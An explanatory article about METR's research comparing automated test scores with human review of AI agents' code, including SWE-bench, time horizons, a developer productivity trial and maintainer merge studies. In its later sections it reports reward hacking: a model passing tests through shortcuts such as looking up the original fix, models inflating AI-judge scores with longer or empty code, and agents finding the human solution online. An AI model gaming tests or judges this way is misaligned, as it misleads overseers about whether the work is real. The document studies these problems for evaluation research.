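# Passing tests versus being mergeable: METR's comparison of automated and human scoring of AI agents' code

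## Time horizons, test-based scoring and the 2025 developer trial

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research organisation, measures what AI systems can do on their own. Its *Research Update* (August 2025) compares two ways of grading code from an AI agent, meaning a language model that can run commands, edit files and work through a task in steps. In algorithmic scoring, a program grades the code, usually with pass-or-fail tests. In holistic scoring, a reviewer judges whether the work as a whole is usable, including its tests, documentation and style. The agent's code often passed the tests, but none of the submissions METR reviewed by hand was fit to merge into the project without changes.

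METR made the comparison because two of its results from earlier in 2025 seemed to conflict. In the first, a leading AI model had roughly even odds of completing a programming task that takes a person an hour. In the second, a randomised trial, experienced programmers took longer to do their work when they could use AI tools built on models of the same generation. Whether the results really conflict depends on how METR measured each one, and the first relied on automated tests.

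### How tests grade an agent's code

Open-source software is kept in public repositories, collections of code that anyone can read and propose changes to. A user who finds a bug or wants a feature files an issue. Someone then writes a fix and submits it as a pull request, a proposed set of changes, which a maintainer (a person with authority over the project) merges or rejects. A careful contributor also includes tests, small programs that run the code on known inputs and compare the result with the right answer.

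Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned this record of past work into a benchmark, *SWE-bench*. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests before and after applying each human fix, and dropped any pull request where no test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks.

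For each task, the agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. It produces a patch, a file that specifies which lines to change. The grading program applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the agent has never seen. The "fail-to-pass" tests check whether the agent has solved the problem. They fail on the old code and pass with the golden patch, the original human solution that the project had accepted. The "pass-to-pass" tests pass both before and after the golden patch, and check that the agent's patch has not broken something else. The agent gets credit only if every test in both groups passes.

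OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives the example of a user of SymPy, a Python library for algebra, who reported that the function `kernS` crashed on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The fail-to-pass test calls `kernS` on that text and checks that the result equals the expression `2*x/(x-1)`. A patch gets full marks if it passes this test and breaks none of the older ones, even if the code is clumsy.

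SWE-bench Verified is the cleaned-up version of the benchmark that OpenAI released with that post. Many of the original tasks were unfair. In one, the issue described a setting in the scikit-learn library that had no effect, but the hidden test checked for a deprecation warning whose exact wording the developers had settled in a discussion the agent could not read. OpenAI had 93 programmers screen 1,699 tasks, with three reviewing each task, and removed 68.3% of them for vague issues, unfair tests or other faults. The final set has 500 tasks. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that annotators rated 39% of these as taking under fifteen minutes to fix and another 52% as taking between fifteen minutes and an hour.

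It is easy to see why people who build benchmarks like this method. The tests already exist, they run quickly, and the same tests can score next month's model with nobody reading any code. Jimenez and colleagues could also add new tasks with little human effort, since their pipeline works on any Python repository. Scores rose fast. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and a year later METR put the best models at around 70 to 75%. (The benchmark has since run its course. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, the company stopped reporting scores after it found faults in 59.4% of 138 hard tasks it audited, and evidence that models had met some of the solutions in training.)

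Tests can grade only behaviour that someone thought to specify in code. METR gives documentation as an example of what this leaves out, since there is no easy way to test the quality of prose. The pass rule on SWE-bench also doesn't depend on whether the agent wrote its own tests or whether the next programmer will be able to follow the patch. Even for behaviour, Brand and Denain note that a passing patch may introduce bugs that the existing tests miss. A score can therefore be too low where tests reject sound solutions, or too high where they let unfinished work through.

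The second error may also grow. Developers now train models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each attempt and rewards the model if it passes. A test suite can be used for this as easily as for grading. METR argues that if training focuses most on what a program can check, models may improve more at that part of the job than at the rest, and benchmarks that grade the same way will overstate how useful the models are in practice.

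### The 50% time horizon

A score of 70% on a benchmark is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the tasks are. In the METR paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed human working time as a common unit of task difficulty. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a human needs for tasks that the model is predicted to complete successfully half the time. It does not measure how long the model itself runs, which is usually several times less than a person needs.

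The researchers assembled 170 tasks, nearly all in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. One 56-minute task is to write a Python script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from examples. An eight-hour task might be to make a financial simulation run thirty times faster. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and a task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by successful attempts. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no successful attempt. Each model tried each task about eight times, and a program scored every run as a success or a failure.

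The last step is to fit a curve to each model's results:

p = σ( β · (log h − log t) )

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. The fitting procedure chooses β and h for each model. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p is σ(0), which is one half.

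Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that was among the best available in March 2025, had a horizon of about one hour. With h at 60 minutes, the curve gives it a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task. Its chance on tasks of other lengths also depends on β. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon for 80% success is typically four to six times shorter than the horizon for 50%. If the ratio is five, Claude would have an 80% chance on a twelve-minute task, β would be about 0.86 (using natural logarithms), and the chance on a two-hour task would be about 36%. The figures that assume this ratio only illustrate the shape of the curve, since METR's fitted slope for this model may differ.

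"Half the time" is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, a later model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The trend across models attracted more attention than any single figure. Time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and by 2026 the newest models' horizons were too long for METR's set of tasks to measure reliably. The individual estimates are much rougher than the trend. In a later note, METR put the usual error at a factor of about two in each direction, so an estimate of one hour is compatible with thirty minutes or two hours. METR also had few tasks around that length. According to the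 critical post *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 fell between one and four hours.

All 170 tasks were scored automatically, which Kwa and colleagues list among the differences from realistic work. The people whose times define the scale were, like new contractors, unfamiliar with the code. On a small set of METR's own pull requests, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers, and the models' results fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'. A task rated at one hour on this scale may therefore take someone who knows the project well much less than an hour.

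In March 2025 METR thought the time horizon helped explain why models that beat experts on exams were still of limited use at work. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which announced the paper, said that current models almost always succeeded on tasks under four minutes and rarely on tasks over about four hours. This implied that they should be at least some help with tasks of intermediate length.

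### The developer trial

METR was meanwhile collecting data on that kind of work. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. Each had, on average, worked on their repository for five years and made 1,500 contributions to it. The repositories averaged over a million lines of code and had high standards for contributions.

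Each developer listed real issues that needed doing anyway and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed on that issue (25 early issues were randomised differently, which made little difference to the result). Defining the tasks before developers knew whether they could use AI helps avoid a problem with earlier field studies, which counted lines of code or pull requests. AI can inflate both without anyone getting more done.

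On issues randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any tool they liked, or none if they expected no benefit. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in assistant and agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the other issues, they could not use generative AI. They finished 246 issues averaging two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. They reported the time they spent, including time on any changes that pull request reviewers requested.

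To estimate the effect, Becker and colleagues fitted the equation

log T = a + b · AI + d · log F + error

where T is the time an issue took, AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 if not, and F is the developer's own forecast for the issue without AI. The forecast stands in for difficulty. The percentage change in time is then e^b − 1. This correction made a real difference: in the raw averages, AI-allowed issues took 34% longer, but by chance they had also drawn slightly longer forecasts (116 minutes against 106).

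With the correction, issues took 19% longer when AI was allowed, a figure that METR (2026) sometimes rounds to 20%. The confidence interval is wide, from 2% to 39% longer, and its lower end is close to no effect. Some other ways of computing it, such as resampling developers as well as issues, gave somewhat wider intervals. So the trial is better evidence against a large speedup than for a slowdown of any particular size. The researchers still found a slowdown when they changed their assumptions, and replacing self-reported times with the length of screen recordings barely changed the estimate (25% against 24% on the same issues).

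Nearly everyone had expected a large speedup. The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, while the 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts whom the researchers asked forecast cuts of 39% and 38%, respectively. More surprisingly, the developers still believed afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%. They misjudged the effect of AI even though they had predicted fairly well which issues would take long.

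### Why the two results clash

Suppose a developer gives a one-hour task to an agent that succeeds half the time, and that writing the instructions and checking the answer takes ten minutes. If the agent fails, the developer starts again and spends the full hour. On average the task takes 40 minutes, a third less than without the agent. Many issues in the trial took about an hour. The average was longer, but even a two-hour task, where the curve above gives a 36% chance of success, would take about 87 minutes on average instead of 120. Developers who found the agent useless could also have stopped using it.

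Something in this arithmetic has to be wrong. The unit of time may be the problem, because an hour for a maintainer may correspond to several hours on the scale that defines the horizon, and at five hours the same curve gives Claude only a 20% chance of success. METR suggested another explanation, which is that the two studies treated success differently. In the time-horizon study, an agent succeeded when a program accepted its output. In the trial, the clock kept running while the developer brought the work up to the project's standard and made the changes a reviewer wanted. If code that passes the tests still needs a lot of work before a maintainer will merge it, the half of the tasks that the agent was expected to complete are not finished, and most of the expected saving could disappear.

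## The August 2025 study: 18 coding tasks scored by tests and by review

METR gave an agent issues from the developer trial and scored its submissions by tests and by review, to find out how much work remains on code that passes its tests. For each issue, METR already had the human fix, the tests that came with it and a record of how long the developer took.

### Tasks, agent and scoring

METR used 18 issues, 15 from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library with 8 million lines of code, and three from hypothesis, a Python testing library with about 100,000. METR kept only issues where the human author had written unit tests, and started with the shortest. The developers had spent between 20 minutes and four hours on each, with an average of 1.3 hours, compared with two hours in the trial. But according to METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a later study with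 real maintainers, the human solutions to these issues changed over 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 for the SWE-bench Verified tasks in that later study.

The agent was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model with the one-hour time horizon, in a basic scaffold (the software that turns a model into an agent). It could search, view and edit files, run Python and use the command line. METR set up a working copy of each project as it stood before the human fix, so the agent didn't have to install anything. Staff also read every issue to check that an agent could solve it without private knowledge. Both projects hold their discussions in public, which makes such knowledge less likely to be needed.

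METR determined the algorithmic score by running the human author's tests, known as the reference tests. The agent never saw these tests and had to pass them all, as on SWE-bench.

For the holistic score, METR picked one run per task at random and read what the agent had submitted. METR ran out of time for three of the 18 tasks, which left 15 submissions. The reviewers looked for five kinds of flaw: wrong or missing core functionality, inadequate tests, inadequate documentation, problems with linting (automated checks for style and common mistakes), formatting or types, and any other quality problem that would probably stop a maintainer from merging the code. A submission counted as mergeable only if it had none of these flaws.

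The agent had internet access, and in several runs it found the human's pull request on GitHub. METR excluded those runs, then checked every other run on the same issues and found a few more. It also confirmed that none of the passing submissions had special-cased the tests.

### What the two scores showed

The agent passed the reference tests in 38% of runs, give or take 19 percentage points. METR reviewed 15 submissions, and none was mergeable. These two results cover different sets of runs. Of the 15 reviewed submissions, only four (27%) had passed the tests.

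| Flaw | Submissions that failed the tests (11) | Submissions that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality | 11 of 11 (100%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Test coverage | 10 of 11 (91%) | 4 of 4 (100%) |
| Documentation | 8 of 9 (89%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Linting, formatting or types | 8 of 11 (73%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Other code quality | 7 of 11 (64%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |

Two of the tasks needed no documentation. Every submission had at least three of the five flaws, nine had at least four, and three had all five. Apart from core functionality, the flaws were about as common in submissions that passed the tests as in those that failed. METR takes this as a sign that passing the tests is a poor guide to the quality of the rest of the work, but with only four passing submissions, the study could have missed a fairly large difference.

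METR also estimated how long a person would need to make each submission mergeable. The average was 42 minutes, or 26 minutes for the four that had passed the tests, with a minimum of 15. That implies about 48 minutes for the eleven that failed, so the submissions that passed were closer to mergeable on average. Still, 26 minutes is a third of the 1.3 hours that a developer took to complete the average task, and the share would be larger if the agent had mostly passed on the shorter tasks. METR describes these estimates as very rough. The people who made them compared the agent's code with the human's and had written neither.

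The pass rate also helps test the other possible explanation for the clash, that an hour for a maintainer corresponds to several hours on the time-horizon scale. On the illustrative curve from the previous section, Claude has about a 44% chance of succeeding at a 1.3-hour task. Multiplying the length by five to allow for the maintainers' familiarity with the code lowers that chance to about 17%. The observed 38% is closer to 44%, which suggests that the unit of time isn't the main problem, though the lower end of METR's interval (19%) is close to 17%.

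METR makes a similar comparison and concludes that the core logic of these tasks is no harder than that of benchmark tasks of about an hour. In a footnote, METR adds that the tasks might even be easier, because people new to a project take longer and so inflate the benchmark times. This seems backwards, because if newcomers are slower, a task that takes a maintainer 1.3 hours would take a newcomer longer and should be harder than a benchmark task rated at 1.3 hours.

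### A function that passed its tests

One of the stdlib-js issues is a request for a function that extracts part of a string by grapheme clusters. A grapheme cluster is what a reader sees as a single character, though a computer may store it as several units. A family-of-four emoji, for instance, is four emoji joined by invisible characters, and JavaScript's built-in `slice` can split it. The new function, `sliceGraphemeClusters( str, start, end )`, should keep it whole.

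The human author wrote 26 test cases. They check, among other things, that slicing "hello" from 0 to 3 gives "hel", that negative positions count from the end, that an end position past the end of the text causes no problems, and that family emoji stay intact.

The human's solution counts the clusters with an existing library function, then goes through the text one cluster at a time and collects those between the start and the end. The agent's solution lists every position where one cluster ends and the next begins, then returns the text between two of those positions. The agent's code passed every test, and METR judged the two versions functionally identical.

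The reviewers nonetheless marked the submission down in the other four categories. The agent's code is longer than the human's, doesn't use the library's function for counting clusters, and includes argument type checks that METR calls redundant. It also sets the number of clusters to the number of breaks plus one and then checks whether the result is zero, which it can never be. The tests, documentation and formatting fell short too. The function is only about forty lines, but METR notes that the full pull request needed a lot of other code. METR estimated the repair time at 15 minutes.

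This function returns the right answer, so its flaws matter mostly to the maintainers, who would have to look after the extra code in a library that already has 8 million lines.

In the type-alias task from hypothesis, by contrast, the algorithmic score reflected a real fault in the agent's code. Hypothesis generates random inputs for testing other programs, and a user had reported that it could not do so from a type alias, a programmer's new name for an existing type (such as `Point` for a pair of numbers). The agent's fix looks up the type behind the name and generates values of that type. That is right in most cases, but hypothesis also lets users register their own way of generating values for a type, and the agent's code ignores this for aliases. Two of the human's tests cover this, and the agent failed both.

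METR estimated that the type-alias submission would take 20 minutes to repair. It estimated 30 minutes for another stdlib-js function, `forEach`, although the reviewers found nothing wrong with the core functionality. So on individual tasks, a submission that fails its tests may be closer to finished than one that passes.

### How far 15 submissions can carry the conclusion

Zero successes in a small sample doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. An exact 95% interval runs up to the rate p at which a result this bad would have only a 2.5% chance:

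(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.025

p is about 22% for 15 submissions and about 60% for the four that passed the tests. If half of all passing submissions were mergeable, a sample of four would still contain none about one time in sixteen. METR's first chart showed an interval from zero to zero, which is what the simplest formula gives when there are no successes. On 13 August 2025, METR replaced the chart with a flow diagram and noted the error.

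The sample supports the claim that code can pass tests without being mergeable. It can't establish how often this happens, especially since most of the tasks came from a single project.

The review scores also leave room for doubt because the reviewers were METR's own staff, who do not decide what these projects accept, and they knew that an AI had written the code. They also did not score any human submissions. The human solutions had met the projects' own standards for merging, but nobody knows how many would have had no problems marked in any of METR's five categories. METR's later study used maintainers as reviewers, did not tell them whether a human or an AI had written the code, and included human patches for comparison.

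In a prompt it published in full, METR told the agent to search the project for context, test its solution and run any linting steps the project had. METR also said the reviewer would not know the project well, so the agent should include evidence that the fix worked, detailed testing instructions and any scripts it had used for testing. METR did not mention documentation for the new code or explain what either project expects in its tests. An agent that followed these instructions closely might well have submitted one-off scripts where a maintainer wanted tests in the project's usual format. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), Rein, a METR researcher, raises the possibilities that people may struggle to specify tasks clearly enough for AI systems and that algorithmic scoring may lead METR to overestimate what the systems can do.

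But the prompt can't explain every problem. METR told the agent to run the linters, but 11 of the 15 submissions had linting, formatting or type problems. In the type-alias task, a comment on the issue named the file where the tests should go, and the reviewers still found the tests inadequate. The agent could also have looked at how the rest of the project did things. The grapheme issue, for example, links to a similar module it could have used as a model.

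Even if the testing and documentation categories were ignored, no submission would be mergeable, because each had at least three flaws and would still have at least one. For `forEach`, however, the only remaining flaw would be in linting, and linting flaws are often quick to fix.

METR also cautioned that stdlib-js and hypothesis are large, mature projects with hundreds of contributors, and need strict standards that much other software doesn't. By choosing issues with plenty of tests, METR may also have selected unusually well-defined ones. It spent only a few hours on the agent's instructions, used a simple scaffold, and gave the agent a single attempt with no feedback. METR thought that prompts tailored to each project, with good examples, might narrow the gap. The result therefore describes what a standard agent did with little help in early 2025, and METR did not present it as the best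 the model could do.

### Whether training on tests widens the gap

METR worried that rewarding models for passing tests would widen the gap, but it had no data to support this. The agent did make decent but incomplete progress on the softer parts of the work, and METR thought those might be improving at a similar pace from a lower starting point.

*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), which compares different rewards applied to the same starting model, provides some support for the worry. Reinforcement learning on correctness alone raised the share of issues the agent solved from 35.2% to 39.6%, but raised its score for verification precision only from 26.8 to 28.5. When the researchers also rewarded verification, that score reached 41.7 and the share of issues solved reached 43.0%.

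Passing tests and being mergeable can diverge more dramatically when a model cheats. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team at Alibaba's AI lab trained a coding model on test results and monitored how it passed. On average across three versions of SWE-bench, 28.6% of its runs passed using a suspected shortcut, such as looking up the original fix. Late in training, the pass rate could stay high while the share of honest passes fell sharply. When the team penalised shortcuts during training, such passes almost disappeared, and honest ones rose from 40.2% to 60.5%.

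But training on tests does not seem to make agents neglect everything else. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on runs selected only because they passed the tests, and the share of runs in which the agent wrote its own tests rose from 74.6% to 80.5%. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) compared thirteen recent models and found that those with higher scores on programming contests also wrote code with fewer maintainability problems (a correlation of −0.96). This is evidence against a simple trade-off between passing tests and writing maintainable code, though Kadam counted the problems with an automatic analyser, and a model can improve a great deal on such a count without meeting a particular project's standard.

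METR suggested that AI judges might help. If a language model can assess documentation or readability reliably enough for its scores to serve as a reward, developers can train for those qualities too, and the gap is less likely to be a fundamental barrier. Huang and colleagues tried a version of this, in which a second model compared several possible next steps as the agent worked and chose the best according to four criteria, such as whether the step yielded useful information or avoided careless errors. Training on the resulting runs raised test accuracy to as much as 42.6%, compared with 36.6% for selection by tests alone. However, the judge could see the human solution, and its criteria concerned how the agent worked, so the experiment does not show whether a maintainer would have liked the code any better.

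Models can also learn to exploit an AI judge. The Qwen Team found that when a judge scored web pages from their source code and screenshots, the model learned to write longer and longer code to raise its score. Kadam describes a similar case in which a model trained only for code quality learned to submit empty code or comments. It is also unclear how well such judges agree with people. In one study Kadam cites, an AI judge's readability scores barely correlated with human ratings (0.02), while in Kadam's own check on a sample of 114 outputs the correlation was 0.67. *Trace2Eval* (2026) reports human-level agreement on several aspects of quality, after experts helped write the scoring guide and the researchers refined it against human scores.

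The Qwen Team avoided the problem of ever-longer code by having the judge operate each web page in a browser and score what happened. This works because a web page responds to clicks. A judge of documentation has only the text to assess.

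## Larger studies that ask whether maintainers would accept the code

For a study published in March 2026, METR recruited four maintainers with authority over what their projects accept: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx (a tool for building documentation) and one from pytest (a tool for running tests). They reviewed 296 pull requests that AI agents had written for 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The reviewers in METR's August 2025 study read only 15 submissions and had no authority over what stdlib-js or hypothesis accepts.

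### How the maintainers reviewed the patches

The patches came from existing runs of five models: an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5. METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project in its historical state, and the maintainers reviewed it on GitHub much as they would any other. They either accepted it or requested changes, gave their main reason for any rejection, and rated how close the patch was to being mergeable. METR didn't tell them who had written each patch, though they might have guessed from the style or remembered the human version.

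In the main analysis, the maintainers reviewed only patches that had passed the tests, and METR counted the rest as rejected. Some conditions favoured the agents. METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, and it deleted stray debugging files before the review. But each agent had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would usually get comments and revise. The maintainers' decisions were also hypothetical, unlike the decisions behind merge rates in live projects.

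Reviewers can be harsh or inconsistent with anybody's code. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 golden patches, all of which the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. On average, they rated the golden patches about 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejections were probably over details on which maintainers differ.

METR then divided each model's merge rate by 68%. For example, a raw rate of 34% becomes 50%, meaning the model's code was acceptable half as often as the human-written code. The test scores needed no adjustment because every golden patch passes the tests.

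On this adjusted scale, merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass. In the raw data, about 56% of the agents' attempts passed the tests and the gap was 34.9 points, so maintainers accepted about 37% of the passing AI patches. They accepted 68% of the human patches.

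METR's error estimates leave out the uncertainty in the 68%. With only 47 patches, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 80%, which would put the gap between about 18 and 30 points. The gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so some of this variation may reflect how strict each reviewer was.

The agents did better here than in August 2025, when METR's staff found none of the four passing submissions mergeable. The tasks were much smaller this time, and the maintainers ignored inadequate tests, one of the most common flaws in the earlier study.

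### Why maintainers turned patches down

Maintainers could reject a patch because it didn't properly fix the issue, because it broke other code, or because the code itself was poor (too wordy, for example, or out of line with the project's conventions), and they gave all three reasons. Since these patches had passed the tests, some of the rejections were for faulty behaviour that the tests had missed, not just for matters of taste.

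The mix of outcomes changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its patches also passed the tests without fixing the issue. Claude Opus 4 hardly improved on the acceptance rate, but fewer of its patches failed the tests and more fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Anthropic models, although 61 of its patches passed the tests, compared with 63 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

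### The time horizon under each standard

METR also fitted the time-horizon curve to both sets of scores. It estimated each task's length as the geometric mean of the rough time range that annotators had assigned to it in SWE-bench Verified, so a task rated at 15 minutes to an hour counted as 30 minutes.

| Model | 50% time horizon, scored by tests | 50% time horizon, scored by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
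| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

METR calls this roughly a sevenfold overstatement for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The minutes aren't comparable with METR's main series, where GPT-5's horizon is over two hours, because the tasks differ and were timed differently. The ratio should also be read with caution. The annotators' shortest range was "under fifteen minutes", so a two-minute task and an eight-minute one look the same in the data, and the figures in the maintainers' column depend on extending the curve past the data.

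There is another reason to think that the sevenfold drop in time horizon sounds worse than it is, and that the 24-point gap is safer to quote. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rises across tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes. If SWE-bench tasks behave the same way, a modest drop in the success rate is enough to move the fitted horizon from 50 minutes to 8.

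### Were merge rates rising?

Test scores improved faster than merge rates, by 9.6 percentage points a year. The standard error is 5.5, so the difference is significant at the 10% level but not at 5%. The estimate is also sensitive to which models are included. When METR kept only models that had been the best available on release, which meant dropping GPT-5, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, merge rates improved faster than test scores.

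The size of the gap is much better established than its growth, because METR scored hundreds of patches both ways, and in every project the tests passed more of them than the human reviewers did. The trend is estimated from the slope through five release dates spread over little more than a year, so one unusual model can change it. METR's analysis of time horizons couldn't establish whether the gap is growing either, since the 95% interval for the difference in doubling times ran from −158 months to 2 months.

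*Are LLMs not getting better?*, a post on the blog Entropic Thoughts, argues that the same merge rates haven't risen since early 2025. It compares three descriptions of the data (a gentle upward slope, a single step up in late 2024, and a flat line) by testing how well each predicts one model's merge rate when fitted to the other four, repeating this for every model. This method is called leave-one-out cross-validation. The flat line had the lowest average squared error, at 0.0100, compared with 0.0117 for the step and 0.0129 for the slope. The blogger concluded that language models had not become better at programming for over a year.

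Five models are too few to support that. Taking square roots gives a typical error of about 11 percentage points for the slope and 10 for the flat line, and such a small difference is weak evidence for a year of stagnation. With four points to fit, cross-validation also tends to favour the simplest description, whether or not it is true. Here it favoured the flat line even over the step, though the blogger thought the step might be real and METR reports a large improvement between Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Since the method missed an improvement that large, it could easily miss a gradual one too.

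The series also mixes flagship models with mid-sized ones and ends with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. The blogger acknowledges in a postscript that later models may have taken another step up, but that nobody had measured their merge rates as carefully. The blogger's claim that METR's data don't demonstrate a steady rise is better supported.

### Tests that reject sound code

Counting every failed patch as a rejection is only fair if the tests don't fail good code. METR had maintainers review 31 failed patches from 27 issues and found one issue (3.7%) where the tests had rejected a valid patch. Correcting for this made little difference to the merge rates. But METR didn't pick the patches at random, and with one case in 27, the true rate could be as high as 19%. At that rate, by a rough calculation, about half of the 24-point gap would remain.

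OpenAI reported far higher figures for faulty tasks in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, its audit of SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI had recommended this benchmark of longer and more realistic tasks as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, with a researcher making the final call, and five engineers reviewed each one separately. The agents and researcher judged 200 tasks broken and the engineers judged 249, so OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

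The tasks had four kinds of fault. Some tests were too strict, like the scikit-learn one that required an exact warning message. OpenAI attributes this to contributors writing tests to check one particular change, without thinking of other ways to solve the problem. Some prompts left out requirements, and others pointed the model in the wrong direction. Other tests checked too little, which the engineers picked as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark.

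OpenAI's 30% and METR's 3.7% can both be right. OpenAI counted broken tasks of every kind, on a different benchmark, while METR counted issues where the tests had rejected a good patch. An agent's patch may still be wrong even if the task's test is too strict. SWE-bench Verified had also been through human screening meant to remove unfair tests. As models improve, though, bad tests should account for more of the remaining failures. OpenAI's earlier audit of SWE-bench Verified, which looked at hard tasks, found faults in well over half of them.

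### FrontierCode: writing the maintainer's standards down

Having maintainers read every patch is slow, and they have to do it again for each new model. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, tried to capture maintainers' judgement once and reuse it. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, June 2026) presents 150 tasks by more than 20 open-source developers, who spent over 40 hours on each task and wrote the criteria for their own projects.

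Some criteria are blockers, which a maintainer would treat as a hard stop. Correct behaviour is one, but a blocker can also concern speed or how much of the code a patch touches. The others, such as readability, affect the score without preventing a merge. The scoring rule is:

score = 0 if the patch fails any blocker; otherwise, score = weight of the criteria met / weight of all criteria

Several of the checks address problems that METR and OpenAI ran into. To check the agent's own tests, the grading program runs them on the old, broken code, where they should fail. A language model adapts the reference tests to the agent's code before they run, so that a sound solution doesn't fail for using a different function name. Another language model assesses the patch's quality. The agent also gets the project's guidelines on testing, formatting and style, which METR's August 2025 prompt didn't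 include.

One task, from a C++ project, is to write a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning in the program. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used it for only the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly to the error stream. The user sees the same text, so no test of the program's present behaviour would catch the problem. But if someone later changes where `LOG_WARNING` sends its output, the message will be split in two. The maintainer had made this a blocker, though a more relaxed maintainer might have merged the patch and fixed it later.

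At launch, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best scores, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on the hardest 50. These scores are not the share of mergeable patches, because a patch that clears every blocker can still lose marks for style. The share of patches that cleared every blocker was therefore at least as high as the score.

Cognition has since revised the benchmark twice. Version 1.1 gives zero to runs flagged for unfair use of the internet, such as looking up a solution, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. Version 2.0, released in October 2026, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. Some blockers require an agent to infer unstated requirements, such as that a bug reported in one place also needs fixing in similar code elsewhere. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 45.5%, followed by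 GPT-6 Astra with 42.8% and Grok 4.7 with 28.6%. The same models scored 54.6%, 53.3% and 47.6% on version 1.1, so comparing scores across versions would mostly measure the change in the benchmark.

Cognition also trains its own models, so it has an interest in the results. Its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised a score of 50.0% on version 1.1, close to the leaders. On version 2.0, the model scored only 23.9%, behind five of the seven other models in Cognition's comparison, so the new version doesn't seem designed to favor SWE-2. But outsiders can't check the tasks, because Cognition keeps them private to stop models from training on them.

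SWE-2 also provides evidence about METR's worry that training will improve what tests can check while other qualities lag. Cognition built it by further training another model, Kimi K3, with reinforcement learning. The score rose by 5.8 points on FrontierCode 1.1 and by the same amount on Terminal-Bench 4, whose tasks come with detailed specifications and automatic checks. At least in this case, the gains weren't limited to test-based scoring.

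The benchmark's standard may be higher than the one projects apply. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the code that the project merged, partly because Cognition's checks kept finding cases that the merged code didn't handle. METR's maintainers likewise rejected almost a third of the golden patches, but METR adjusted its scores for that and Cognition doesn't. A score of 45.5% therefore can't be read as 45.5% of what a good human contributor would achieve.

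### METR's update of November 2026

Time horizons had meanwhile outgrown METR's original tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model solved nearly everything in the set. On 20 November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

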